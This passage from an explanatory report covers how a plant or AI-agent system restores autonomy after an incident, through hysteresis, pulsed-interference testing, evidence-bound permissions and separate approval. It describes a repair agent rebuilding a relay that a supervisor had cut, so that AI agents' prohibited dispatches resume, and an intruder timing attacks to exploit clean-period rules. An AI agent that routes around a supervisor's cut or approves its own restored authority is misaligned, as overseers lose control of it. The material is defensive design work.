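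Automatic repair can undo this order. *From Emergence to Reversibility* gives the example of a supervisor who cuts a relay to stop AI agents from sending prohibited dispatches. A repair agent detects only a broken link and builds a replacement, so the dispatches resume without anyone reopening the original path. A plant's network has the same problem if it switches to a cellular modem whenever its main link fails. Before isolating anything, the utility has to disable such backups or restrict them too.

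### Hysteresis and repeated switching

If the same threshold removes and restores a permission, a system close to that threshold will repeatedly lose and regain the permission. Oktenli calls this permission flapping. It can make a downgrade ineffective even if the downgrade works correctly each time. Suppose forged readings lead the tank's controller to pump at full rate, and the detector catches the forgery in one minute out of five. If the cap on pumping ends with the next reading that passes the detector, the pump still runs at full rate for four minutes out of five, and the tank overflows in about 14 minutes instead of 11. If lifting the cap takes ten passing readings in a row, the cap stays on because the detector catches another forgery before the count reaches ten.

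Hysteresis prevents flapping, or rapid switching back and forth, by using separate thresholds for reducing and restoring authority. On the tank, the cap could come on when the cumulative test's running total exceeds 5 and come off only after the total has stayed below 3 for an hour. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* warns that hysteresis must not delay a protective cut that policy requires for a confirmed integrity failure. The system should therefore require the extra evidence only when restoring authority.

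The minimum clean period has to be longer than the 4.5 minutes the tank needs to regain the safety margin that Al Maruf and colleagues require, and it has to suit the detector's false alarm rate. Suppose the utility requires a full day without an alarm, and each false alarm restarts the clock. On average, the cumulative test, with one false alarm every ten days, would take about 25 hours to meet this requirement. The chi-square test would take 2.2 days with the higher threshold and more than 360 years with the lower one, which gives 14 false alarms a day.

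In simulations by Shihab and colleagues, an asymmetric policy, which cuts authority faster than it restores it, first raised authority 10.7 steps after conditions began to improve, while a symmetric rule took 17.1. These figures measure only the first increase, not the return to full authority, and a policy that has cut authority further has a lower boundary to cross for that increase. On average, 56% of the asymmetric policy's increases after the disruption came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% for the symmetric rule. Requiring a larger margin or a longer run of good scores slowed recovery, so designers can adjust the rule if it restores authority too readily.

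### Testing with pulsed interference

An intruder who knows how long the clean period lasts can exploit it. If the tank's cap ends after ten clean minutes, the intruder can stay quiet for ten minutes, gain a minute of full pumping, trigger the cap again and repeat. Oktenli therefore wants testers to attack the recovery rule by switching interference on and off, and to plot the system's permissions throughout. The plot shows whether authority falls when it should, returns too early, or swings back and forth.

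On the tank, testers could repeatedly forge one reading, varying the pause between forgeries from one minute to several hours. If they can repeatedly regain full pumping, the utility could double the clean period after each relapse. A ten-minute period would grow to 21 hours after seven relapses. But an intruder could then keep the controller restricted with about one forged reading a day. After repeated relapses, it is better to stop automatic recovery and send someone to find the cause.

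### Why a plant takes longer than an online shop

Before restoring authority, *GATE-DT* has to resolve whatever blocked the action and recheck the affected records. In the emulated retail system, each disruption lasted ten minutes, and the developers then measured how long the AI agent took to regain full authority.

| Disruption | Time to cut authority | Time to regain full authority |
|---|---|---|
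| Delayed or inconsistent data | 32 ms | 56 s |
| Equipment failures | 45 ms | 69 s |
| Cyberattack and fraud | 24 ms | 82 s |
| Surge in demand | 39 ms | 64 s |
| All of these together | 61 ms | 118 s |

Restoring autonomy took at least 1,500 times as long as reducing it, and the difference was greatest for the cyberattack. The developers did not test how long the system should stay at each level before moving up, so the figures show that a slow return is workable but do not establish that a minute or two is enough.

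They also leave out most of the work a plant would face. The emulator ended each attack on schedule, so nobody had to find an intruder, replace a device or drive to a site. It also processed at least 2,000 events a second, whereas the tank supplies one level reading a minute. In the NIST conveyor scenario, replacing and validating one controller's program requires a planned outage of about four hours. The tank's utility might then need about a week: a day in shadow to cover the daily cycle of demand and electricity prices, three days to reopen three connections, and three more to restore three levels of authority.

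### Tying permission to its evidence

A restored permission can become outdated. Suppose the tank's controller passes every check on Monday and an engineer installs a new version on Tuesday. Monday's shadow trial didn't test the new version. Oktenli would tie each restored permission to the sensor data, software version and policy that justified it, so that a change in any of them cancels the permission until the system has checked again.

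*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) offers a proof that a system which does not recompute its authority at the moment of action will eventually act on authority that is no longer valid. The proof assumes that conditions keep changing until the original justification fails, so it is mostly a precise restatement of the problem. *GATE-DT* reports that when the developers switched off the check that runs immediately before execution, the share of executed autonomous actions that broke a rule rose from 1.9% to 3.6%.

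For the tank, the permission to pump at full rate could list the program's checksum, the version of the settings, the current key and the date of the last sensor check. The program beside the pump would compare this list with the present state before each command. It would also require a level reading less than two minutes old.

### Who authorises the return

The autonomous controller should not approve its own return to autonomy, because an intruder who still controlled it would approve immediately. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, an agent proposes a repair and a separate supervisory process, which the agents cannot modify, approves it. The paper also raises the question of who currently holds authority, since that may have changed during an incident.

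Official guidance differs on who makes this decision. U.S. Cyber Command requires approval from the security manager or a specialist cyber team before a recovered group rejoins the network. In the draft guide by Powell and colleagues, an incident commander ends the response and judges when production has returned to a steady state. In one scenario, the commander is the factory's operations manager, who works with IT staff, engineers and a safety officer. A security manager may not know whether a pump is behaving normally, and an operations manager is under pressure to resume production. It therefore makes sense to require both to agree before the system regains full authority, and to have someone confirm their approval with the physical key at the site.

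### The cost of waiting too long

Delaying the return of autonomy has drawbacks. The fallback usually performs worse than the autonomous controller, an isolated plant uses up its stores and its clocks drift, and tired staff may start to bypass the restrictions. Another day of checks is worthwhile if it prevents more expected loss than it causes.

Suppose, as before, that an overflow would do $9,900 of damage, and that each day on the floats costs $50 in extra electricity and labour. If a day in shadow reduces the probability of a hidden intruder who would flood the tank from 5% to 2%, it saves an average of 0.03 × 9,900 = $297, which is more than it costs. If the next day reduces the probability only from 2% to 1.6%, it saves about $40, which is less than it costs, so the utility should move on to the next step. For a plant whose failure could kill people, the same small reduction could justify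 weeks of waiting.

U.S. Cyber Command allows a faster recovery without replacing or reinstalling every device, but asks for a documented analysis of the risk of reinfection. Oktenli likewise rejects a single recovery rule for all weapons, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack cannot wait as long as a munition near civilians. Restoring authority in stages reduces what is lost by waiting in either case. The tank's controller could first adjust the pump within 10% of normal demand, which recovers some of its usefulness while the floats still guard against an overflow. The utility could restore permission to fill the tank to 4.5 metres last.
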